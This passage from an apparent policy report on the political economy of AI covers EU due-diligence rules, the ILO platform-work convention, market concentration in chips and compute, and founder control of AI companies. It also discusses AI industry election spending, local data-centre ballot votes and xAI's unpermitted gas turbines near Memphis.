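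The largest technology companies, including Meta and Google, will be well above the threshold. The EU counts only sales made there, so a developer with sales of €6 billion would fall below the threshold if only a fifth of them, €1.2 billion, were in the EU. The French developer Mistral has far too few employees to be covered. ESG Dive reported that the law firm Ropes & Gray estimated the new thresholds would exempt 70 per cent of the companies previously covered.

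Regulators will be able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or up to €3 billion if its sales are €100 billion. But the EU dropped its common rules on civil liability, so a moderator or miner seeking compensation would have to rely on the law of a member state. The directive could oblige Meta to examine its contractors' counselling and working hours before moderators fall ill. It will probably do less for miners, because a company obliged to look for harm may still be unable to find out where its ore came from. NVIDIA questioned 130 suppliers and could not trace all its minerals.

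A related change may make tracing harder. Under the EU's revised rules on sustainability reporting, companies with fewer than 1,000 employees can refuse to give their customers information beyond what a voluntary standard for small businesses covers. This spares a small labelling firm from filling in dozens of questionnaires, but it also lets a firm conceal problems that the standard doesn't cover.

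The European Commission presented the cuts as relief for small and medium-sized firms. Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption campaign group, found that the Commission had deferred to American and selected business interests and bypassed its own guidelines, according to *By invitation only* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). Small firms did have a grievance, since large customers passed questions down to them, but releasing a company with 4,000 employees from the directive addresses it only indirectly.

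### The new convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work, Convention 193, on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, and the United States voted against. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) notes that the treaty covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi rides and deliveries.

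Several provisions address complaints in the African survey. Workers may leave a situation without undue consequences if they reasonably believe it puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, applies this to online workers exposed to harmful content, which would give them a form of recourse. A platform must also explain in writing, on request, any significant automated decision that reduces a person's access to work. If it withholds pay or closes an account, it must offer a review with appropriate human involvement. Mechanical Turk's requesters, by contrast, could refuse to pay without giving a reason.

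The convention is weaker on pay. Platform workers who count as employees must receive at least the minimum wage, if their country has one, but governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. If the minimum were $2 an hour and a self-employed labeller made $1.20, a government could consider extending it, decide not to and still comply. The convention does require governments to classify workers mainly by how they work and are paid, so a platform can't turn an employee into a contractor just by writing it into the terms.

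The convention may also miss many of the people in the African survey, because it defines a platform as an entity that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work. Pidoux and colleagues distinguish such platforms from outsourcing firms like Sama, where human managers supervise staff. Only three of the survey's 67 respondents had worked entirely from home. The convention clearly covers a labeller who gets tasks through a website in Argentina, but it might not cover a moderator at a desk in Nairobi unless a court decided that Sama's or Meta's software was organising the work. Its definition of an intermediary includes subcontracting chains only between a platform and its workers, so a developer that merely buys the finished labels is the platform's customer, not an intermediary.

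De Stefano, who helped the workers' side during the negotiations, interprets the treaty broadly, arguing for example that a review must involve a person who can reverse the decision. Employers will no doubt read "appropriate human involvement" more narrowly. More detailed guidance might have settled such questions, but the ILO ran out of time to adopt it alongside the treaty as planned.

ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that the convention binds only states that ratify it, which must then put it into effect through national laws or other measures. In *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, Littler, an American law firm that represents employers, considers ratification unlikely in the United States but more likely in many European countries. In September, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their labour minister to ratify the convention,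 according to BWI's *Mauritius*. For data workers, ratification by Kenya, Argentina or the Philippines would matter more than ratification by the United States, because states must apply the convention to platform workers on their own territory. De Stefano adds that the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern the terms, which would help an Argentine worker whose contract names a court in California.

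### Direct contracts and collective bargaining

A developer could take responsibility for its data workers by hiring them directly, without waiting for a treaty. If Meta had employed the moderators directly, they would not have had to spend years arguing over who their employer was, and Meta would have handled their complaints and redundancies itself. Direct employment suits steady work such as moderation better than a project that needs Tagalog speakers for one month. It also doesn't guarantee good treatment, as the case of Samsung's chip workers shows.

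A developer can also write better terms into its contracts. Pidoux and colleagues cite earlier research that found conditions at outsourcing firms could improve when clients demanded it. Doubling the pay of the 1,108 people Sama laid off, from $400 to $800 a month, would have cost Meta about $5.3 million a year, less than a twentieth of what it committed to the first year of its academy for building workers. A contractor that doubled wages on its own, however, would probably lose the work to a cheaper rival.

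Collective bargaining would let workers seek such terms themselves. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court recently gave outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. Moderators would still need a union that the government recognises and an employer willing to negotiate. Even then, an agreement with Sama would have protected them only while Sama kept the contract. The agreement would have to bind Meta as well to remain in force if the work moved to another contractor.

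## How concentrated control of AI infrastructure is

Concentration needs to be measured separately for each layer of the AI supply chain, because an average would show little about who can refuse or overcharge whom. Many firms sell data work, which is why Meta could move its Kenyan moderation work from Sama to Majorel. TSMC has to buy its extreme-ultraviolet machines from ASML, the only company that makes them. The other layers fall somewhere between these extremes.

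### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures a whole market by squaring every company's share and adding up the results. Suppose four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same figure, here about 3.3. Squaring the shares gives larger companies extra weight, so the company with 40 per cent accounts for more than half of the index. A merger between companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. If the two smallest companies merged, the index would rise from 0.30 to 0.34. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18 (written there as 1,800, because the shares are percentages instead of fractions).

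ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so the concentration index for that market is 1. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that sits next to AI processors, and with three suppliers the index is at least a third.

### Minerals, fabrication and chip design

Mineral production is concentrated more by country than by company. The US Geological Survey estimated that China produced about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2024, and Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt. Several Chinese companies produce gallium, so a concentration index by company would be much lower. But a government that controls export licences can make them all act like a single seller to foreign buyers. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025 for about a year. Copper is much less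 exposed to this kind of control because Chile, the largest producer, mines a little under a quarter of the world's supply.

TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9 per cent and the Chinese company SMIC 5.4 per cent. These three shares give an HHI of 0.532, and the remaining companies could add at most 0.009 because each is smaller than SMIC. Contract chipmaking is therefore about as concentrated as a market with 1.9 companies of equal size.

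TSMC's position in AI is probably stronger than that, because contract chipmaking includes simple chips for cars and washing machines, which many plants can make. 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, reported that 79 per cent of TSMC's third-quarter wafer revenue came from the advanced processes that AI processors use, those of 7 nanometres or smaller. Its operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs, was 58.7 per cent. A margin that high rarely lasts if customers can take the same order elsewhere, although an efficient company can earn a good margin in a competitive market. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more and more openly on its October earnings call.

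NVIDIA has a smaller lead in chip design than TSMC has in manufacturing, mainly because Google designs its own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25 per cent of the AI compute that chip designers have sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed. Google's own chips therefore make up about 19 per cent of the world total. NVIDIA's share is probably a little over 60 per cent, with AMD, Amazon and Huawei supplying most of the remainder. If NVIDIA's share were 60 per cent, it and Google alone would produce an index of 0.40, equivalent to 2.5 equal companies.

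For years Google kept most of these chips for its own data centres, which left other buyers little choice. That is changing now that Anthropic leases them and Google is building up stock to sell complete systems. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA has disclosed several times that its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. NVIDIA therefore has to be careful about offending any of them, particularly when they are designing chips of their own.

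### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. To add up different chips, Epoch converts each into an equivalent number of NVIDIA H100 processors, based on its top speed at a simple kind of arithmetic. The conversion is rough because a chip with a high top speed may still perform poorly on some tasks. Nobody publishes a register of chip purchases, so Epoch relies on analysts' estimates to divide NVIDIA's sales among its customers.

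The cloud market is similarly concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67 per cent of what businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which cites Synergy Research Group. Amazon's share fell by two percentage points over the previous year, while Google's rose by two. This market includes a lot of ordinary computing, such as storing a retailer's stock records, so it is only a rough guide to who controls AI infrastructure.

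AI developers often don't own the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of the compute each developer used in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceX's AI business. If these five were the whole market, the concentration index would be 0.22, the same as for about 4.5 developers of equal size. The ranking at the top is uncertain because Google DeepMind's real figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so an index covering every user would be considerably lower.

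By these estimates, frontier developers are a less concentrated group than the companies that design and make their chips, and open-weight models about four months behind give customers further choice. But compute is an imperfect measure of a developer's market share, because a developer may use it for research that earns nothing yet. Revenue is also imperfect, because OpenAI and Anthropic account differently for models sold through cloud partners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains the difference. If a customer paid a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic would book all $100 as revenue and then pay the cloud company for computing and a share of the sale. Before 2026, OpenAI would have booked only $20 from an equivalent sale of its own models and paid nothing for the computing. Anthropic's reported revenue from cloud sales would therefore have been five times OpenAI's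 even if customers had spent the same amount on each company's models.

### What the biggest buyers are spending

The shares of compute over the next few years depend largely on who is building now. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiles the capital spending of the four biggest American buyers. The forecasts are for the calendar year 2026:

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October | Spent, July to September |
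| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |

The October forecasts total $720 billion to $740 billion. The January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate. The four companies spent 84 per cent more in the third quarter than a year earlier, and they expect to spend more again in 2027. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter total went to parts of the company outside its cloud business.

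A newcomer would need about $140 billion in a year to match Meta, which spends the least of the four. Even a company with that much money can't always get what it orders. Microsoft's October forecast was $5 billion lower than its July one because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

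The spending has also used up most of the cash that had kept these companies independent of lenders. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. For Amazon, Google and Meta, it was negative in the latest quarter. West (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June that an industry that had long paid for its data centres out of revenue had begun to borrow for them, often in ways that outsiders find hard to follow. Lenders could check these companies' power by refusing to finance more building. But they could also entrench the companies, since a bank would rather lend $20 billion to Amazon than to a start-up.

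### What the map of 9,700 organisations measures

Market shares describe one layer at a time, but Cen and colleagues tried to measure concentration across the whole network of organisations. Starting from 36 model providers, their software searched for news of deals month by month from November 2022, and a language model recorded who supplied, funded, owned or worked with whom. Cen and colleagues could check 46 of 50 randomly sampled records against the original documents, and found one error, an established deal recorded as proposed.

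The concentration figures cover only the map's established ties between companies and exclude names that appeared fewer than three times. They include the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every company has the same number of ties and approaches 1 if one company has nearly all of them.

| Kind of tie | Companies | Gini | Share of the top 10 per cent | HHI | Equal companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
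| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38 |

An HHI of 0.054 would normally describe a very competitive market. TrendForce's revenue shares for contract chipmaking give a figure about ten times as high. The difference arises because Cen and colleagues count every reported relationship equally, whatever it is worth. ByteDance's plan to buy $14 billion of NVIDIA chips, if it went ahead, would count as one tie in the month a newspaper reported it, and so would a small software firm's agreement to try out a chatbot. A deal also counts again each month it stays in the news. Microsoft and OpenAI have a recorded tie in all 48 months of the data.

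The way the index is calculated lowers it further. Each tie has two ends, and all companies' shares must add up to 1, so even a company involved in every tie could have a share of only one half. Cen and colleagues think that weighting companies by revenue would probably give a higher figure. Their numbers are useful for comparing kinds of tie, and suggest that compute is more concentrated than data, which fits the evidence from market shares, but they can't show whether NVIDIA can raise its prices.

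Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, but not all the measures support this. The Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10 per cent have mostly risen since late 2023, but so has 1/HHI, the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, which rises when concentration falls. Suppose two companies have half the ties each, and 98 small ones then join and take 20 per cent between them, leaving the original two with 40 per cent each. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.78, because the 100 companies are now very unequal, but the HHI falls from 0.50 to 0.32. Something like this has probably happened as thousands of small firms have started using AI. The HHI is more relevant than the Gini coefficient to the concern that a few companies could set terms.

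The map is more informative about organisations' positions in the supply chain. A method called SpringRank treats each supply relationship as a spring that pulls the supplier towards a position one step above its customer, then finds the heights at which the springs stretch least. TSMC ranked furthest upstream, with a score of 1.60, ahead of the chip company Groq at 1.41 and the data-centre company Crusoe at 1.25. American federal agencies and the armed forces ranked near the bottom, as buyers. ASML supplies TSMC and so should rank above it, but it is missing from the top of the list. The ranking includes only organisations with at least 50 recorded ties, and searches that start from model providers seldom find sales of lithography machines, so an indispensable company can be almost absent from the map.

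Cen and colleagues also looked for possible chokepoints. They divided the network into clusters of organisations that mostly deal with one another, then counted each organisation's ties to other clusters. In compute and hardware, NVIDIA had ties with 165 organisations outside its own cluster, and AMD, in second place, had ties with 48. A failure at NVIDIA would apparently spread further than one at AMD, but the count doesn't show how quickly customers could switch between them.

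### When suppliers own part of their customers

The HHI treats every company as independent, but many AI companies own parts of each other. According to The American Prospect (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission documented circular financing in January 2025, in which cloud companies' investments in AI developers came back to them as sales. Microsoft, for example, has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, which has spent heavily on Microsoft's cloud.

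Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends $4 billion of it on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company now owns a stake in the developer and can report $4 billion of revenue. Car makers similarly lend customers the money to buy cars, and the developer may well have needed the servers anyway. But the cloud company is funding part of the demand for its own servers, and that demand could disappear quickly if it stopped investing.

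Some loops are longer, such as one in the data of Cen and colleagues that begins with Microsoft investing $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 was a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft can't be paying for most of its own sales this way, because its investment in G42 was less than 1% of OpenAI's commitment. Announcements also exaggerate the ties. NVIDIA signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but in February 2026 Jensen Huang said the figure was "never a commitment", and press reports put the likely investment at about $20 billion.

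Other ownership stakes connect layers of the industry that look separate. ASML led a 2025 funding round for the French developer Mistral, which gave it about 11 per cent of the company and a seat on its strategy advisory committee. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which was then also working for Meta's rivals. Rivals that send data to Scale AI have to trust that Meta will not learn what they are working on.

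Even a small non-voting stake can weaken competition. If a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses its profit on that customer, but a stake in Anthropic would give it a share of Anthropic's profit on the same customer. In a hypothetical case where either company would make a $100 profit on the customer and Google owns 10 per cent of Anthropic, Google's net loss is $90 instead of $100, which gives it slightly less reason to cut its prices. An effect that small would be hard to notice next to the two companies' eagerness to have the better model.

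Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has examined how much influence large investors have over AI developers. In November 2024 it found that Google did not have material influence, the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises, over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but no higher level of control. Both decisions rested on legal rights and the facts at the time. A developer with no other source of chips might still defer to an investor, regardless of its contract.

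The number of independent developers therefore depends on what the count is for. Of the five in Epoch's estimates, Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceX's AI business belong to companies with large data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, much of it from companies that have invested in them, so none of the five is independent of the owners of AI infrastructure. Yet the five compete with one another, and Anthropic has some protection because the four suppliers that have invested in it are also competitors. If Amazon offered bad terms, Anthropic could take more of its business to Google.

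### Who can overrule the founder

Market share shows how much power a company has, but how much of that power one person holds depends on who can vote against or dismiss them.

Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders because his special shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary ones carry one. If a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company in shares like these, and everyone else has ordinary shares, the founder has a majority of the votes when

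10*x* > 1 − *x*

A shareholder with ten votes per share has a majority of the votes if they own more than one eleventh of a company, or about 9 per cent, and all other shares carry one vote. In 2025 Zuckerberg owned roughly 13 per cent of Meta and had about 61 per cent of the votes. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, but he has enough votes to defeat these proposals. He can also replace directors who disagree with him.

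Google has a similar share structure. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes between them but gave up managing the company in 2019. Sundar Pichai decides how to spend the roughly $200 billion Google is investing this year, though the founders could overrule him if they voted together.

Musk's control varies between his companies. Before SpaceX absorbed xAI, SpaceX told the American communications regulator that he had about 42 per cent of its shares and 79 per cent of the votes. Tesla has one vote per share, and Musk held only about 15 per cent at the end of 2025, so other shareholders can in principle outvote him. In 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion, after finding that he had too much influence over the directors who approved it. Tesla then moved its legal home to Texas, and in November 2025 its shareholders approved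 a larger package that could eventually raise his stake to about a quarter. The next month, Delaware's supreme court restored the first package.

Musk can also be on both sides of a deal. In early 2026 Tesla put $2 billion into xAI, which he controlled, and later got permission to convert that investment into a small stake in SpaceX, which he also controls. Tesla's shareholders have to rely on its other directors to check that the price in such a deal is fair.

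By contrast, Jensen Huang owns less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA, and his shares have no extra votes. Shareholders could dismiss him, though that would be unwise given the company's performance over the past few years. Market concentration and personal control therefore don't necessarily go together, since the founder with the most powerful position in the chip market is easier to remove than Zuckerberg, whose company buys those chips.

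OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to give final control to people who do not profit from the company. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them, regardless of the size of its stake. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. However, most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so they would often be supervising themselves.

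OpenAI's earlier non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. He had no block of votes to protect him, and the board's right to remove him was undisputed. But the board could not make the staff stay without him, and if they had left, it would have been in charge of a company with few researchers and an angry supplier of compute.

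The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but they hold special shares that let them elect a majority of its directors. Directors hire and fire the chief executive, so the trust could in principle remove Dario Amodei through the directors it chose. Shareholders, however, normally vote on mergers and on changes to a company's charter, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami listed founder control first among their points from Anthropic's October 2026 filing. If the founders hold many votes, they and the trust could block each other. Anthropic's original design also lets a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Unlike OpenAI's board, the trust has never publicly tried to remove a chief executive, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff and suppliers would accept its decision.

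## Whether infrastructure owners gain political power and who can check them

Shareholders and trustees might restrain a founder. Voters, officials, courts and workers can try too, but they will find it hard if the founder's company already has power over the government.

Economic power can turn into political power in two ways. A company can pay for influence by hiring lobbyists, circulating draft bills or funding election campaigns. It can also benefit from structural power, which the American political scientist Charles Lindblom described in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and *The Market as Prison* (1982). Politicians need jobs and growth to stay in office, but in a market economy private owners decide whether to invest. A government can forbid a company to build a factory but can rarely order it to build one, so it has to make investment attractive. If a new law makes it less attractive,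 owners invest less, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Lindblom argued that nobody has to plan or even threaten this punishment, because officials who see it coming drop the law themselves.

Structural power is harder to measure than campaign donations because its clearest effect is that a bill is never introduced. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's funders and developers as working through networks of power and wealth that they also try to sustain. That description covers both structural power and influence through donations, but a company can have one without the other. For example, it might spend millions on losing candidates and still get every permit it asks for.

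### What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

The AI industry spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were not the main donors, but together they spend about that much on capital investment every hour.

Most of the money came from two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*,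 that the network set out to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules.

Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections, though such a gift can free up other money for elections.

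The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress without getting a more sympathetic candidate.

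After that the industry became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most spent on any candidate in these races went to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, according to Stan, but she lost.

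Super PACs often advertise how many of their candidates won, which is a poor measure of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows why, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI committees modelled themselves. Fairshake's side won 91 per cent of its races overall, but this included all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, where its money could have mattered. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

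The money may still have had an effect. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, who gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures alone. Graham might have lost by more without the help. Public First had its best result in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who then lost his seat, but he might have lost anyway. A super PAC may also influence lawmakers who win. A senator who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores might decide not to regulate AI, and election results wouldn't show that.

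Still, the state laws that Leading the Future wanted Congress to override remained in place at the start of December, and the network had just over $20 million left of the around $100 million it once had. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How much governments depend on AI investment

The evidence for structural power is stronger. *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* (LeFlore, 2026) states that AI-related spending accounted for more than half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. If the economy were growing by 2 per cent a year and AI spending provided 1.1 points of that, a president who stopped the spending would reduce growth to 0.9 per cent and anger voters, whatever the merits of the decision.

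LeFlore works for Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation. The figure probably overstates the dependence, because much of the equipment comes from Taiwan and other countries, and imports do not add to American output. Some of the money and workers would also have gone to other uses. But even an effect half as large would give a government a reason to hesitate.

A government that depends on AI investment may hesitate to act against AI companies, but that doesn't mean it will do what they want. It may not depend on any one company, and it can be much harsher with a developer that has close rivals than with the industry as a whole.

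### Where the railroad comparison holds

American railroad companies in the late nineteenth century had both kinds of power. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman warns that AI could bring back the politics of that period. Between 1870 and 1890, the United States spent 2.24 per cent of its GDP each year on railroads. He compares this with a forecast by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on data centres will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of GDP a year.

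The first figure is historical, and the second is a forecast for a future in which AI becomes the backbone of the economy. The four largest buyers expect to spend about $725 billion worldwide this year, a little over 2 per cent of American GDP. That is already close to the railroad rate, but spending would have to rise much further to match the forecast.

Zuckerman argues that only the best-financed companies can train a frontier model, just as only very rich investors could build a transcontinental railroad. The railroad era made a few industrialists enormously wealthy. They formed alliances called trusts, which let them charge monopoly prices, and bribed politicians to leave the trusts alone. The journalist Derek Thompson cites the historian Richard White's argument that railroads also created the modern lobbying industry.

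The comparison with railroads holds well for structural power. Railroad companies could choose where to lay track, and a town that the line missed might wither. Towns therefore competed to offer them land and money, and the companies didn't need to bribe councils. More than thirty American states have offered data-centre companies tax breaks for much the same reason.

The railroad comparison fits the sale of AI services less well. A farmer with one railroad nearby had to pay its rates or let the corn rot, whereas someone who dislikes Claude's price can switch to Gemini. NVIDIA and TSMC come much closer to having a monopoly like that railroad's. AI chips also become outdated within several years, while track laid in 1880 could carry trains for decades. An AI company that stops spending will soon lose its position, but the need to keep spending also makes it hard for anyone without a fortune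 to stay in the business. Zuckerman points out that as people increasingly use AI to find information, the companies that run it could steer their choices without their noticing, a form of influence the railroads lacked.

Railroad owners lost some political fights even at their strongest. In the 1870s farmers persuaded several Midwestern states to cap freight rates, and the Supreme Court upheld the caps. Congress created a federal railroad regulator in 1887, but the courts left it with little power for nearly twenty years. Later reformers gave voters in many states the ballot initiative, which lets citizens propose a law and vote on it directly. Zuckerman lists the initiative among the remedies for the corruption of the railroad age.

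### Forty-one local votes on data centres

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and chose the more restrictive option in 40. They approved 27 limits or statements of opposition and rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews of large developments.

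The 40 results vary greatly in strength. Five measures ban data centres completely, twelve ban some of them, and three, all in Maine, stop new development for only six months. Nine of the results were advisory votes, which no official has to follow.

Some measures are aimed specifically at AI. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. At Musk's estimate of roughly three kilowatts per processor, 20 megawatts would run about 6,700 processors. A frontier training run needs something like 116,000, so a developer would have to win a vote to build a site for one in Grove City, though an ordinary data centre for local businesses might not need voters' approval.

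Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years. Voters' reasons had little to do with market shares or data labellers. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that an October university poll in Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, found 71 per cent support for a temporary ban on new data centres. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat there, had called his opponent "the face of data centers".

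Lindblom's mechanism was weak here because threatening to take the investment elsewhere puts no pressure on people who already want it to go. A data centre needs thousands of builders for a year or two but few permanent staff, so a town that refuses one loses mainly tax revenue and gives up far fewer jobs than it would by refusing a car plant.

The votes changed where companies can build, and probably made building slower and more expensive. They did not affect data centres already running, or who owns them. The United States has more than 19,000 incorporated towns and cities, and a developer that loses a vote in one can apply to another with fewer organised opponents or a greater need for money. The 41 places were not a random sample, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where a project or a campaign has already mobilised residents.

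### xAI's turbines around Memphis

Musk's AI developer xAI built first and dealt with objections later. Since 2024 it has used gas turbines to help power its Colossus data centres around Memphis. The Memphis site is in a majority-Black community that already led Tennessee in emergency hospital visits for asthma, LeFlore writes. For about a year, most of the turbines there had no air-quality permits. xAI called them temporary and put them on wheels. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

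For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would not need permits because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued under the federal Clean Air Act in April 2026, alleging that there were at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, and that they could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

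Outsiders took a long time to establish how many gas turbines xAI was running. Simon (2026), in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, reported that turbines were running in violation of federal rules. In July, Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, used the regulator's emails to show that the number had reached 59. The number peaked at 69, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*.

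Stanciuc reports that about 94 per cent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. They breathe the same air as their neighbours in Southaven but cannot vote against Mississippi officials. A federal lawsuit was one of the few ways they could object.

At the end of July, the company agreed with the Mississippi regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The removal is scheduled to run from August 2026 to July 2027 (Begeek, 2026, *SpaceXAI promet enfin de retirer ses turbines litigieuses d’ici 2027*). The NAACP continued its lawsuit because the agreement allowed some turbines to stay for almost another year.

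The court has since ruled for the NAACP twice. On 19 October it refused the US Justice Department's request to end the case, and on 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the court did not have to agree with it and that the plant was not exempt as a mobile source of pollution. The holding on mobile sources could matter well beyond Southaven if other companies have been relying on trailers to avoid permits. But the court has not reached a final judgment, and xAI has not had to pay a penalty.

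A penalty might not deter the company much anyway. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the original 27 turbines as one continuing violation and imposed the maximum for a full year, the fine would be about $1.2 billion. The turbines' 495 megawatts could run about 165,000 processors at three kilowatts each. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the roughly 220,000 processors at Colossus 1, and at that rate 165,000 would bring in about $940 million a month. Waiting a year for permits could therefore cost the company several times more than the largest plausible fine.

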